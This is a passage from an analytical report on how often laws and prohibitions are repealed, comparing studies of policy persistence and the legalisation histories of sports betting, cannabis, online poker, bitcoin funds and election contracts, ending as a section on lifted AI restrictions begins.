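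The same problem affects any search for what re-bans have in common, because a shared feature is informative only if the legalisations that lasted don't have it. The best candidate for such a feature is that the legalisation was accidental or half-finished. Congress did not mean to legalise intoxicating hemp, Thailand's parliament never wrote the rules meant to accompany the ministry's order, and India's market grew out of an exception that courts had made decades before online play existed. In each case, the lawmakers who later closed the market had never voted for it in the form it had taken. Nearly all of the surviving state legalisations began with a deliberate vote.

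The lack of a licensing system may also make a new ban more likely, though the evidence for this is less clear. Licensed companies have something to lose and usually accept rules that reduce complaints. But California had no state licences for medical cannabis suppliers for about twenty years, and its medical cannabis law survived. The alcohol trade before 1920 was licensed, employed hundreds of thousands of people and supplied about a third of federal revenue in some years, and the United States still banned it. The income tax, introduced in 1913, had made that revenue easier to give up.

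Visible disorder was decisive in bringing back the ban in Oregon, the only one of the four cases that began with a public vote. In the other three, sweets in petrol stations, cannabis shops on tourist streets and reports of suicides sped up the new bans.

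## How often laws of any kind are repealed

In the last chapter, the chance of a ban ending within ten years ranged from 11 to 39 percent depending on which bans were included. Economists and political scientists have studied much larger sets of laws, in most cases by following them from the day they passed, whether or not they were later repealed. Few of these laws are prohibitions. Some researchers count only formal repeal as the end of a law, while others count the loss of funding or any amendment, and these definitions give very different rates.

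### Close referendums since 1900

In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, traced what had become of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected after 1900. Comparing all approved policies with all rejected ones would be misleading, because approved policies are usually more popular and might last longer for that reason alone. Freitas-Groff therefore kept only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage and used a method called regression discontinuity. A measure with 49.9 percent of the vote is nearly the same as one with 50.1 percent, but only the second becomes law. If campaigns cannot control their results that precisely, chance largely decides which side of the line a measure lands on. Any later difference between the two groups then comes from passage itself:

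effect after t years = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

Arizona voters approved medical cannabis in 2010 with 50.1 percent of the vote, and the law is still in force. Adult use failed in 2016 with 48.7 percent, but voters approved it in 2020, so the narrow defeat delayed legalization by four years.

Across all the policies, passage raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Most of the narrowly failed policies that eventually became law did so within a few decades. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, meaning the gap between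 the two groups takes that long to halve. It then closes more slowly, leaving about 40 points after a century instead of the 25 that a constant half-life would leave.

The half-life measures how much difference winning a vote makes, so it isn't a repeal rate. Estimating one requires looking only at the policies that narrowly passed. If just under 80 percent of them are in force after 100 years, the constant-hazard formula gives a rate of about a quarter of one percent a year, or a 2 to 3 percent chance that a policy disappears within ten years. This rate leaves out some changes, because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if any version of it was. States lifted their cannabis bans at more than fifteen times this rate.

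Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to declining attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal whichever way the vote went, and few people want to reopen the question. Consistent with this, policies that had drawn more public attention well before the vote persisted less. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came round to policies after they passed, or that policies created their own supporters. A policy's subject, political leaning and expected cost made little difference to its persistence.

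Freitas-Groff also estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to its time in force. The gap during the first century can account for only about 60 of those years, and the rest is extrapolation. Only policies from before the mid-1920s have a hundred-year record. The effect may also be smaller for measures that don't come down to a close vote. In a simulation, it was about 25 percent smaller after a century for measures with more than 55 percent support, which would probably have passed eventually even if they had failed at first.

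Campaigners can sometimes reverse a narrow defeat by holding another vote. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz applied the same method to local votes on land conservation and found that a narrow defeat led, on average, to about 0.28 more successful measures later. If no town passed more than one extra measure, roughly one in four made up for its defeat.

### Ten years of danger in Congress

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, followed landmark federal laws from 1951 to 2006 in a 2010 article, *The Lifecycle of Public Policy*. Ragusa counted repeals by Congress and found that the yearly risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls. Ragusa's 2020 book with Nathaniel Birkhead also found that repeal is most likely within ten years. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that a law that lasts longer has usually acquired defenders, because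 companies and citizens have come to depend on it and people resist losing a benefit more strongly than they campaigned to get it.

A second explanation for the fall is sorting. Suppose that half of all laws face a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, the other half face a 1 percent chance, and neither figure changes. The average hazard starts at 5.5 percent. By the twentieth year most of the vulnerable laws are gone, and the average among the survivors is about 2.3 percent, although no law has become safer. Sorting can't explain why the hazard rises at first, which probably reflects the time opponents need to win enough seats.

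The two explanations lead to the same estimate for a forecaster who knows only a law's age, but to different estimates for an old law known to have little support. That law is fairly safe from repeal if age itself protects laws, but as vulnerable as ever if the fall comes from sorting.

Repeals are also less likely to pass either chamber of Congress than reauthorisations, amendments, appropriations or new laws. Ragusa and Birkhead found this by classifying every bill introduced over 60 years, and the result held after they controlled for other features of the bills. Ragusa thinks bargaining is part of the reason. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, but a simple repeal offers only one alternative, the law as it was before. The party that passed the original law will also defend it as part of its reputation, even if it works badly.

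### Repeals come in bursts

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, listed 89 major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. They used newspapers and historical reference works because the government keeps no list of major repeals. Calculating a hazard also requires the number of laws that Congress could have repealed. If 300 major laws were in force at any one time, which is only a guess, the hazard was about 0.2 percent a year. With 100, it was about 0.7 percent. Both are of the same order as the hazard for state referendums.

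In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Ragusa reports that repeals were most likely when a united party had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Republicans, for example, took both chambers in 1995 after forty years without control of the House. Ragusa and Birkhead's model estimates that one standard deviation more unity raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent, roughly tripling it, for a party in that position, but had no effect for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Ragusa also found that control of the presidency and both chambers was only a weak predictor of repeal by itself.

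The model measures a party's time out of power by counting the chambers in which it was in the minority over the previous ten years. If each chamber is counted once per two-year Congress, the maximum is ten. The Republicans of 1995 scored nine, and the Democrats who take over both chambers in January 2027 will score six. They will also face a president who can veto their bills, so the model gives little reason to expect a burst of repeals in the next two years.

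How long a law lasts unchanged also depends on the circumstances in which it passed. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan say that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government. In a 2010 article, Ragusa found that laws passed under one-party government are safer in their first few years but more at risk later, perhaps because the other party never had a stake in them.

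### Programmes that end and laws that change

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, examined the survival and funding of federal domestic spending programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme could therefore end without Congress repealing the statute behind it. They found that programmes were more likely to end or shrink once the partisan make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

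This result applies poorly to prohibitions. Opponents can end a spending programme by blocking its annual appropriation, whereas a ban stays in force when Congress does nothing. Congress can withhold money for enforcing a ban, as it has done with medical cannabis, but the ban remains law.

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, used a much looser definition of change. They recorded when laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012 were first modified. Of the 2,660 laws in their main analysis, 591 had changed by the end of 2012. Over the 90,780 law-months observed before a first modification, that works out at about 7.8 percent a year. At that rate, more than half of all laws would change within a decade.

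The risk of modification was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then dropped steeply. British laws were more than twice as likely to change in any month as laws in the other countries. Brenner and Fazekas conclude that European laws become stable much sooner than American ones, which stay at high risk for about ten years. That comparison is weak, because no law in their data was more than seven years old. They also counted small corrections as modifications, which parliaments tend to make soon after a law passes.

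Laws that had gone through an impact assessment, an official estimate of a bill's likely effects, were 32 to 42 percent less likely to change in a given month. Brenner and Fazekas don't claim that the assessments caused the difference, because governments don't choose at random which bills to assess. Assessed bills may have been better drafted to begin with.

### Weakening without repeal

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Congress amended it a week after President Obama signed it, which counts as a change by Brenner and Fazekas's measure. It has survived by Ragusa's measure, because the repeal campaign failed in 2017. Scheffler (2024) argues that neither description is adequate, since court rulings and later legislation have left the act much more modest than the version Congress passed. In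 2012 the Supreme Court made the act's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, optional for states, and in 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero.

After the 2024 election, Ragusa expected Congress to make only modest changes to the health law, and he gave two of President Biden's laws, on semiconductor subsidies and clean energy, a good chance of surviving. Congress repealed none of the three, consistent with his forecast, but he underestimated how much it would weaken two of them. A budget law in July 2025 ended many of the clean energy tax credits years early and attached work requirements to the health law's Medicaid expansion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the budget law as a whole would leave about ten million more people uninsured by 2034.

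Freitas-Groff noticed that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so winning or losing made less difference there than in state referendums. A question with many possible answers, such as what a tax rate should be, leaves more room for this than a yes-or-no question. Many bans can also be loosened by degrees, through exemptions, higher limits or licences, so a forecaster has to decide in advance how much loosening counts as the end of a ban.

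Amendments can also tighten a law, as China's changes to its cryptocurrency restrictions did. The European rate of 7.8 percent a year therefore doesn't measure how often bans loosen, even in the countries it came from.

### Which results apply to prohibitions

None of these studies gives a separate rate for prohibitions. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, come closest, because they looked for the largest American repeal campaigns since 1900, successful or not. They used Ragusa and Birkhead's counts of *New York Times* articles containing both "Congress" and "repeal". The four campaigns that stood out were against national alcohol prohibition, the Neutrality Act (in 1939), the Affordable Care Act, and Section 14(b) of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union.

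Mayhew and Yan set the Neutrality Act aside because it concerned foreign policy, which leaves one success in three. A forecast about bans should include it, because the act banned arms sales to countries at war and Congress lifted that embargo two months after war broke out in Europe. Both federal bans on private trade ended, while the health law and Section 14(b) of Taft–Hartley survived. Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of Taft–Hartley nine times between 1948 and 1980, without success. Two bans are a very small sample, though, and both ended during a crisis, one in the Depression and the other at the start of a world war.

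Several other well-known repeals also ended bans. The table includes the two above and three of Ragusa's examples. The speed limit was technically a condition on highway money, which Congress withheld from states that allowed faster driving.

| Federal ban | In force | Length | Changes before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to countries at war | August 1935 to November 1939 | 4 years | None that allowed arms sales |
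| Alcohol | January 1920 to December 1933 | 14 years | Congress allowed weak beer in April 1933 |
| Driving faster than 55 miles an hour | January 1974 to November 1995 | 22 years | Congress allowed 65 on rural interstates in 1987 |
| Immigration of Chinese labourers | May 1882 to December 1943 | 62 years | Congress tightened the ban in 1892 and made it permanent in 1902 |
| Banks owning securities firms | June 1933 to November 1999 | 66 years | The Federal Reserve allowed limited exceptions from 1987 |

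All five bans ended, so we can't use their lengths to estimate how likely a ban is to end. Four of them lasted longer than the ten years in which Ragusa finds repeal most likely. This is consistent with old laws having a low chance of repeal in any given year, because there are so many old laws that some will be repealed every decade.

The banking ban, part of the Glass–Steagall Act, had lost much of its force before Congress repealed it. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let some bank affiliates earn up to 5 percent of their revenue from underwriting securities that banks themselves could not handle. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and to 25 percent in 1996. In 1998 it approved the merger of Citicorp, a bank, with Travelers, which owned a large securities firm, on condition that the new company sell within a few years any businesses the law still barred it from owning. Congress changed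 the law before that deadline. The ban lasted 54 years until the first exception and 66 until repeal.

Ragusa's explanation of why old laws become safe from repeal relies on people who receive something from them, such as pensioners or subsidised manufacturers. Most bans have no such recipients. Their costs fall mainly on a small group of would-be sellers while their benefits are spread thinly over the public, whereas social programmes are protected by having concentrated benefits and widely spread costs. A ban opposed by an organised industry should therefore be more likely to be repealed in any given year than laws in general. Some bans do have defenders who profit from them, such as the casino owners who oppose online casinos, and these bans seem to last longer.

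Declining attention is a good explanation for why the ban on onion futures has lasted so long, but a poor one for cannabis, because campaigners kept public attention on the issue by returning to the ballot. Freitas-Groff's low repeal rate is probably a reasonable starting point for a ban that nobody is spending money to fight, but much too low for one with well-funded opponents.

Bans adopted for an emergency are another exception. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repeals war laws soon after the war ends, and that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed. A ban tied to a temporary danger may lose its purpose within a few years, and its opponents can then argue that it is no longer needed.

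## Speed and routes compared across the five cases

Studies of ordinary laws put the yearly risk of repeal well below 1 percent. The bans in the five histories ended much sooner than that rate would suggest, as one would expect of cases chosen because the bans ended. The cases also differed widely in how long the first opening took and how many places followed.

### The dates side by side

Cannabis has three rows because the states and the federal government lifted different bans at different times. The cryptocurrency row covers only the American bitcoin funds because national bans on cryptocurrency began and ended on different dates.

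| Case | Ban began | Challenge began | First opening | Ban age | Challenge time | Spread time | Route | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting | October 1992 | November 2011 | June 2018 | 25 years 7 months | 6 years 7 months | 3 years 3 months | Court ruling, then state laws | Legal in 39 states, online in 31 |
| Cannabis, medical use in the states | 1913, California | November 1991 | November 1996 | 83 years | 5 years | 19½ years | Ballot measure | Legal in 39 states |
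| Cannabis, adult use in the states | 1923, Washington State | November 1972 | December 2012 | 89 years | 40 years | Not reached after 14 years | Ballot measure | Legal in 24 states |
| Cannabis, federal law | October 1970 | May 1972 | April 2026, licensed medical use | 55 years | 54 years | National at once | Agency decision | Adult use still banned |
| Online poker | October 2006 | June 2001 | April 2013 | 6½ years | 11 years 10 months | Not reached after 13 years | Agency opinion, then state laws | Live games in 6 states |
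| Bitcoin funds | July 2013 | July 2013 | January 2024 | 10½ years | 10½ years | National at once | Court ruling, then agency decision | Legal nationwide |
| Election contracts | April 2012 | January 2012 | October 2024 | 12½ years | 12 years 9 months | National at once | Court ruling, by reclassification | Legal under federal law, disputed under state law |

Poker's challenge comes before its ban because Nevada's 2001 law conflicted with the Wire Act five years before Congress passed UIGEA. The bitcoin funds have a single start date because the SEC could not refuse a fund until someone applied.

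A ban's age poorly predicts how long the campaign against it will take. California and Washington had each banned cannabis for more than eighty years when they legalized it, yet the medical campaign took five years and the adult-use campaign took forty. The challenge times vary less. Four of the seven fall between six and a half and thirteen years, and the median, for poker, is just under twelve.

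### Four starting points

The table below applies the constant-hazard formula to the same five activities, counting one opening for each and starting the clock at four different points. For the oldest ban, the clock starts with New Jersey's gambling ban of 1897, Washington State's cannabis ban, the Wire Act, the first bitcoin fund application, and the end of open election betting in New York around 1940. For the final push, it starts with New Jersey's 2011 referendum, Colorado's first adult-use measure in 2006, the release of the Justice Department's opinion on the Wire Act, and the lawsuits by Grayscale and Kalshi. The two middle rows use federal law for cannabis, so the cannabis clock in those rows ends in April 2026.

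| Clock starts at | Total years | Middle case | Hazard per year | Opening within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest ban | 356 | 84 years | 1.4% | 7% | 13% |
| Federal ban | 111 | 12½ years | 4.5% | 20% | 36% |
| First organised challenge | 96 | 12 years | 5.2% | 23% | 41% |
| Final push | 16½ | 1½ years | 30% | 78% | 95% |

The four estimates of the chance of legalization within ten years range from 13 to 95 percent. All four are too high because every ban in the set ended. Counting from the first challenge instead of the federal ban changes little, because in four of the five cases someone was already contesting the restriction when it began or soon after. The exception is sports betting, where the first challenge came long after the ban.

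Campaigners and journalists tend to quote the last row, but nobody can identify a final push until it has succeeded. In 1988, sixteen years into the NORML petition, the DEA's own judge recommended moving marijuana to a lower schedule. An observer could reasonably have taken that for the last stage, but the first federal opening came 38 years later. Nevada's 2001 poker law also looked like a last stage.

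### How fast other states followed

Once an activity is legal somewhere, the useful question is how soon the next state follows. The counts below start in the year after the first openings and treat 2026 as complete. For cannabis, that adds a year without any change. As the November 2026 election approached, Moritz College of Law's *Drugs on the Ballot* listed no state that had legalised since 2024, and neither of that month's statewide cannabis votes could have added one.

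| Activity | Years | Adoptions | State-years at risk | Hazard per year (95% interval) | Legal within 5 years | Within 10 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting, any kind | 2019–2026 | 31 | 184 | 17% (11–24) | 57% | 81% (68–91) |
| Sports betting, online | 2019–2026 | 28 | 249 | 11% (7–16) | 43% | 68% (53–80) |
| Cannabis, medical use | 1997–2026 | 38 | 924 | 4.1% (2.9–5.6) | 19% | 34% (25–43) |
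| Cannabis, adult use | 2013–2026 | 22 | 526 | 4.2% (2.6–6.3) | 19% | 34% (23–47) |
| Online poker, live games | 2014–2026 | 3 | 598 | 0.5% (0.1–1.5) | 2% | 5% (1–14) |

In a given year, a state without sports betting was more than thirty times as likely to open a market as a state without online poker was to open a poker room. Disagreements over launch dates could not close that gap. For example, CBS Sports dates Delaware's online launch to 26 December 2023 and Legal Sports Report dates it to 3 January 2024, but the choice only changes the online rate from 11.2 to 11.3 percent. The intervals are too narrow, however, because they are calculated as if each state were an independent trial, and states copy one another.

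Counting laws instead of live markets makes more difference for poker than for sports betting. In April 2023, State Bar of Nevada's *2023 Legal Sports Betting Landscape* (2023) named Florida, Kentucky, Maine and Vermont as states with sports betting laws but no legal betting in operation. All four had legal betting by mid-January 2024, so a forecaster could have treated a market within months as nearly settled once a law was signed. A signed poker law was a much weaker sign of a market, since West Virginia took six years to open a game and Connecticut has gone more than five without one. Counting the laws that authorise poker or other online casino games would roughly double poker's rate, to 1 percent a year, and bring its ten-year figure to 10 percent.

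### Rates that rise and fall

None of the activities' adoption records support the constant-hazard formula's assumption that a holdout is as likely to change its law in the tenth year as in the first.

| Activity | Early period | Middle period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting, any kind | 20% a year, 2019–21 | 18%, 2022–23 | 6%, 2024–26 |
| Sports betting, online | 11%, 2019–21 | 16%, 2022–23 | 6%, 2024–26 |
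| Cannabis, medical use | 2%, 1997–2009 | 8%, 2010–18 | 5%, 2019–26 |
| Cannabis, adult use | 3%, 2013–19 | 10%, 2020–23 | 0%, 2024–26 |
| Online poker | 4%, 2013 | 0%, 2014–18 | 0.8%, 2019–26 |

Only sports betting of any kind and poker spread fastest near the start, and poker's peak was two states in one year. Medical cannabis spread fastest between its fourteenth and twenty-second years, and adult-use cannabis between its eighth and eleventh. A rate fitted to the first seven years of adult-use legalisation would have underestimated the rate over the next four by a factor of three.

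Policies that spread between states usually do so slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) describes this as a life course with five kinds of adopter, from a few innovators to the laggards, and argues that the causes of adoption change along the way. Regional neighbours matter more at the start, and pressure from like-minded states matters more later. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted and re-estimated the standard statistical model as they included more of each policy's history. They also cite a 2018 study which found that medical cannabis had spread between ideologically similar states, not neighbouring ones. When the same researchers repeated the work on a longer record, the ideological effect disappeared. Mallinson and Jansa criticise studies that rest on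 eight to twelve adoptions out of fifty, and online poker has only six.

They also discuss cure models, which drop the assumption that every state will adopt in the end. (The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse.) The sports betting record shows how much this can matter. Four of the eleven holdouts, Alabama, Alaska, Hawaii and Utah, have also gone without a lottery for the 62 years since New Hampshire started one. Suppose these four will never allow sports betting. They were then never really at risk, and the eight years that each contributed have to come out of the denominator:

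31 / (184 − 32) = 20 percent a year

The ten-year chance for each of the other seven holdouts rises to 87 percent. But a holdout picked at random has only a seven in eleven chance of being one of those seven, so its chance of legalising is 55 percent, compared with 81 percent in the table. Using only the pace since 2024, two adoptions in 36 state-years, gives 43 percent. The same adoption record can therefore give an 81, 55 or 43 percent chance that a particular holdout will have legal sports betting by the end of 2036. The lower two figures are better guides, because the states most willing to legalise have already done so.

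Cannabis ballot measures provide direct evidence of that sorting. Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws* groups adult-use measures since 2010 by how each state had voted in the previous three presidential elections. Eight of nine measures passed in states that had chosen the Democrat all three times, compared with four of thirteen in states that had chosen the Republican all three times. Few of the 26 states without legal adult use are consistently Democratic.

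### The routes

The next table counts bans by how they ended. The first row covers barriers that a national authority set up or enforced. The count excludes the Emirates' cryptocurrency ban because it is unclear when, or whether, the ban applied to bitcoin.

| Level | Court ruling | Agency decision | Ballot measure | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National barriers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| State adult-use cannabis laws | 0 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
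| State medical cannabis laws | 0 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| State online poker openings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The four court rulings are *Murphy*, the Indian Supreme Court's ruling on bank accounts, *Grayscale* and the Kalshi ruling. The four agency decisions are the Justice Department's opinion on the Wire Act, the reversals by the central banks of Nigeria and Bolivia, and the DEA's April 2026 order. The statute is Pakistan's. State sports betting doesn't fit into one row because many states combined a popular vote, a statute and tribal compacts.

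Congress lifted none of the five American barriers. State courts and agencies lifted almost none of the state bans, and the main exception was the 1975 Alaska ruling on cannabis at home. The table has no column for non-enforcement because it leaves the ban in the law, but it did allow cannabis shops, the Wall Street election brokers and the Iowa market to operate for years.

Citizens put 13 of the 15 adult-use measures on the ballot, and legislatures referred the other two. *Has the U.S. reached a tipping point in marijuana legalization?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) suggested that states without citizen initiatives might be slower to loosen their laws, and for a while they were. But of the 15 states that have legalised adult use since that article appeared, 10 did so through the legislature or a question it referred to voters. By 2018, few willing states with citizen initiatives were left.

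### Do courts and agencies open quickly while legislatures lag?

The cases partly support the idea that courts and agencies open markets quickly and legislatures spread them slowly. Kalshi's lawsuit opened its market in eleven months, Grayscale's in about eighteen, and the Indian exchanges won in less than two years. Other suits took longer or failed. New Jersey lost at every stage before the last and needed six and a half years to win. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sued over onion futures and lost within about a year, and NORML spent twenty-two years on its petition and lost. Agencies have been slower still on cannabis and bitcoin funds.

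Some legislatures moved quickly. Uruguay's parliament legalised cannabis eighteen months after the government proposed it. Sports betting had the fastest spread in the record, and that spread depended mostly on state legislatures. Congress has been slow, leaving the federal cannabis ban in place for 56 years.

The number of decisions it took to open the market separates the cases better. A federal court ruling for Kalshi, or the SEC's approval of bitcoin funds, opened a market across the country in a day. *Murphy* also took effect everywhere at once, but each state then had to make its own decision. This took three years where the states were ready, and it has barely started where they were not, as with poker after 2011.

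### Long quiet and sudden change

Political scientists often describe policy as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. We can test whether the adoption counts fit this pattern by comparing each activity's busiest five years with what an even pace would have produced.

| Activity | Busiest five years | Share of all adoptions | Share at an even pace |
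|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting, any kind | 2018–2022 | 30 of 38, or 79% | 56% |
| Cannabis, adult use | 2019–2023 | 14 of 24, or 58% | 33% |
| Cannabis, medical use | 2014–2018 | 13 of 39, or 33% | 16% |

The busiest window is picked after the fact, so it always shows a faster pace than an even spread would, and the table supports only moderate bunching. Medical cannabis in particular seems to have spread gradually rather than in a burst. National changes are better examples of bunching. Between January and September 2025, American regulators dropped or rewrote most of the previous decade's cryptocurrency restrictions, usually without a new statute.

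Before an opening, the law often stayed the same for years while people kept trying to change it. Voters turned down eight adult-use cannabis measures between 1972 and 2012, and the bitcoin funds' sponsors received more than twenty refusals. Only election contracts had a period without attempts, the eight years after Nadex gave up. Forecasters can use these visible failures to distinguish a ban under constant challenge from one that nobody contests. A burst of openings can also stall. Poker opened in three states in 2013 and in no others until late 2019.

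### What goes with speed

Seven features repeatedly come up as reasons some activities became legal faster than others, but each has at least one counterexample among the five cases.

| Feature | Where it went with speed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| One legal barrier holding back every state | Sports betting after *Murphy* | Online poker after the 2011 opinion |
| Tax revenue | Sports betting | Online casino games, which raise more tax and spread slowly |
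| Organised sellers | Sports betting, bitcoin funds | Cryptocurrency's defeat on the CLARITY Act |
| Existing illegal market | Sports betting, cannabis | Cryptocurrency in China, where the state tightened the ban |
| Legal neighbours | Sports betting, cannabis | Online poker around New Jersey and Delaware |
| Public opinion | Adult-use cannabis in the states | Cannabis under federal law |
| Change of government | Cryptocurrency in 2025 | Online poker in 2018, when a new administration reversed the favourable opinion |

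Of the features compared, having a single barrier common to all states has the strongest case for explaining rapid legalization. The three fastest spreads each followed one decision that bound every state. Poker is the exception, because removing a common barrier helps only where states already want to act. Several states were ready for sports betting before the ruling, but few legislatures were waiting to license online poker.

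**Tax revenue.** Legislators act on forecast revenue, which may be well above what the state collects. Coombs and colleagues compared lottery income in states that opened sports betting at different times and found that it fell by 10 to 13 percent after legalisation. Because a state keeps far more of each dollar spent on its lottery than of each dollar bet on sports, they estimate that combined revenue from the two fell, though the estimate is imprecise. The losses took some years to appear, and by then most states had legalised. Disappointing revenue therefore came too late to slow the spread of legalisation, but it may be part of why the spread has since stalled.

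**Organised sellers.** Ballotpedia lists contributions to 27 adult-use cannabis campaigns between 2010 and 2024. Supporters raised more than opponents in 25 of them and won 16, including a South Dakota measure that a court later struck down. They lost both campaigns in which opponents raised more. In Ohio in 2015, supporters had about nine times as much money and still lost by a wide margin. Moritz College of Law attributes the defeat to voters' concern that the measure would have given ten pre-selected growers a monopoly. Florida's supporters raised $154 million in 2024 and fell short of the state's 60 percent threshold. Money buys a place on the ballot and a professional campaign, but it tends to go to measures that are already popular, so these results are not enough to measure how many votes it moved.

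**Existing illegal markets.** Offshore bookmakers, cannabis dealers and foreign poker sites all served Americans before legalisation, and Polymarket ran an election market abroad. Such markets existed in both fast and slow cases, so they can't explain the difference in speed. They may still be nearly necessary for a campaign, since they show that customers exist. Bitcoin funds are a partial exception, because investors could already buy the coins legally.

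**Legal neighbours.** Berry and Berry based their model of lottery adoption on the argument that a state's neighbours and its own politics have to be studied together, and cannabis shows why. Idaho borders four adult-use states, Washington, Oregon, Nevada and Montana, and allows no cannabis even for patients. Legal neighbours might lead a willing state to legalise, but they have made no visible difference in Idaho.

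**Public opinion.** Adult-use legalisation closely followed the rise in public support. The link was weaker elsewhere. According to American Action Forum's *Primer*, 64 percent of New Jersey's voters backed sports betting in 2011, but they waited more than six years for it. Sports contracts reached Utah and Texas without a vote. Opinion matters most when voters make the decision and least when a judge or regulator does.

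**Change of government.** A new administration can reverse agency policy in weeks, in either direction. The change of government made little difference in *Murphy*, where the Justice Department under a new president still advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case.

These features can be combined into a rule that fits all five histories. One example is that an activity spreads quickly when a single barrier falls, sellers are ready and no established business expects to lose by it. That rule describes sports betting and excludes online casinos, and it may be right. But seven yes-or-no features allow 128 combinations, and the five histories cover at most five of them, so dozens of other rules would fit as well. Choosing among the rules requires testing them on other cases.

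### Adding the bans that held and the bans that returned

Adding the lasting bans on onion futures, organ sales, and gambling in Utah and Hawaii cuts the ten-year chance of legalization from 36 to 11 percent. Some legalizations are also reversed. Forecasters often want to know whether an activity will be legal on a given date, which depends on both the rate of legalization and the rate of reversal.

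Nine national loosenings of cannabis or cryptocurrency rules, from Uruguay's in 2013 to Pakistan's in 2026, have together lasted about 44 years, and one of them, Thailand's, was reversed. That is a re-ban rate of 2.3 percent a year. Call the yearly chance of opening λ and the yearly chance of a re-ban μ. If both are constant, and a ban that returns can be lifted again at the same rate, then

P(open after t years) = λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ) × t))

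The first factor is the share of time the activity is legal in the long run. The second gives the speed of approach to that share.

| List of bans | λ | Opened within 10 years | Open at year 10 | Opened within 25 years | Open at year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five American bans that ended | 4.5% | 36% | 33% | 68% | 54% |
| Those five plus four lasting bans | 1.2% | 11% | 10% | 26% | 20% |
| Four bans by Congress on futures or options | 1.3% | 12% | 11% | 28% | 22% |
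| Eight national cryptocurrency bans of 2018 | 5% | 39% | 36% | 71% | 58% |

Re-bans lower the ten-year figures by only one to three percentage points, but they lower the 25-year figures by ten or more in the two lists with high opening rates. The estimate of the re-ban rate, μ, is based on a single reversal, and its exact 95 percent interval runs from near zero to about 12.6 percent a year. At the upper end, the chance of being open at year ten in the first row drops from 33 to 22 percent.

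American states have been steadier, with no reversal in about 1,000 state-years, so re-bans barely change the state-level forecasts. Trela's *Cannabis Policy in 2026* describes a countermovement that aims to roll back existing programmes. Its Massachusetts measure lost heavily, and an Arizona campaign gave up in May 2026. Organisers in Maine have until June 2027 to collect signatures for a vote on closing the adult-use market there. Event contracts are the more likely source of a first reversal. The appeals court that sided with Nevada in August held that Kalshi's sports contracts amount to gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. A similar ruling from the Supreme Court could close the market in many states at once, without any legislature voting.

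A forecast for a particular state is the product of two uncertain probabilities. The chance that a national barrier falls within ten years is between 11 and 36 percent on the first two lists above. The chance that a given state then follows within ten more years is between 5 percent, at poker's rate, and 81 percent, at sports betting's. The product ranges from about 0.5 percent to about 30 percent, and most of that range comes from not knowing in advance whether states will legalize the activity as slowly as poker or as quickly as sports betting.

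### How much five cases can support

Even at face value, five endings in 111 years give an exact 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 10.6 percent a year, or a ten-year chance of 14 to 65 percent. That calculation assumes the five events were independent, but they were connected. Some states legalised poker in the same laws as sports betting. The sports contracts that Kalshi now sells compete with the bookmakers that *Murphy* allowed. The D.C. Circuit ruled for both Grayscale and Kalshi, and the change of administration in 2025 shaped the current position of cryptocurrency, event contracts and federal cannabis law. Five linked cases provide less information than five independent ones, though nobody can say how much less.

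All five cases also involve something that adults buy for themselves, that had paying customers before it was legal, and that companies could profit from supplying. Because the cases share these features, comparing them cannot show how much the features contributed to legalization. Organ sales, which lack legal sellers, and onion futures, which lost their customers to other products, suggest that they matter a good deal. All five openings also came after 1995, in countries where courts, agencies or voters could overrule a government's preference. The only long record from a country without such checks is China's cryptocurrency ban, which has only grown stricter in thirteen years.

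## AI restrictions that were lifted, delayed or kept

Governments, schools and companies have restricted particular AI products, uses, chips and training runs, nearly all since 2018, but no government has banned AI outright. Some restrictions ended within two weeks, while San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition has lasted more than seven years. Because the restrictions are so recent, the most useful measure is the time from the start of each one until somebody lifted it, loosened it or let it lapse.

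### Regulators and chatbots

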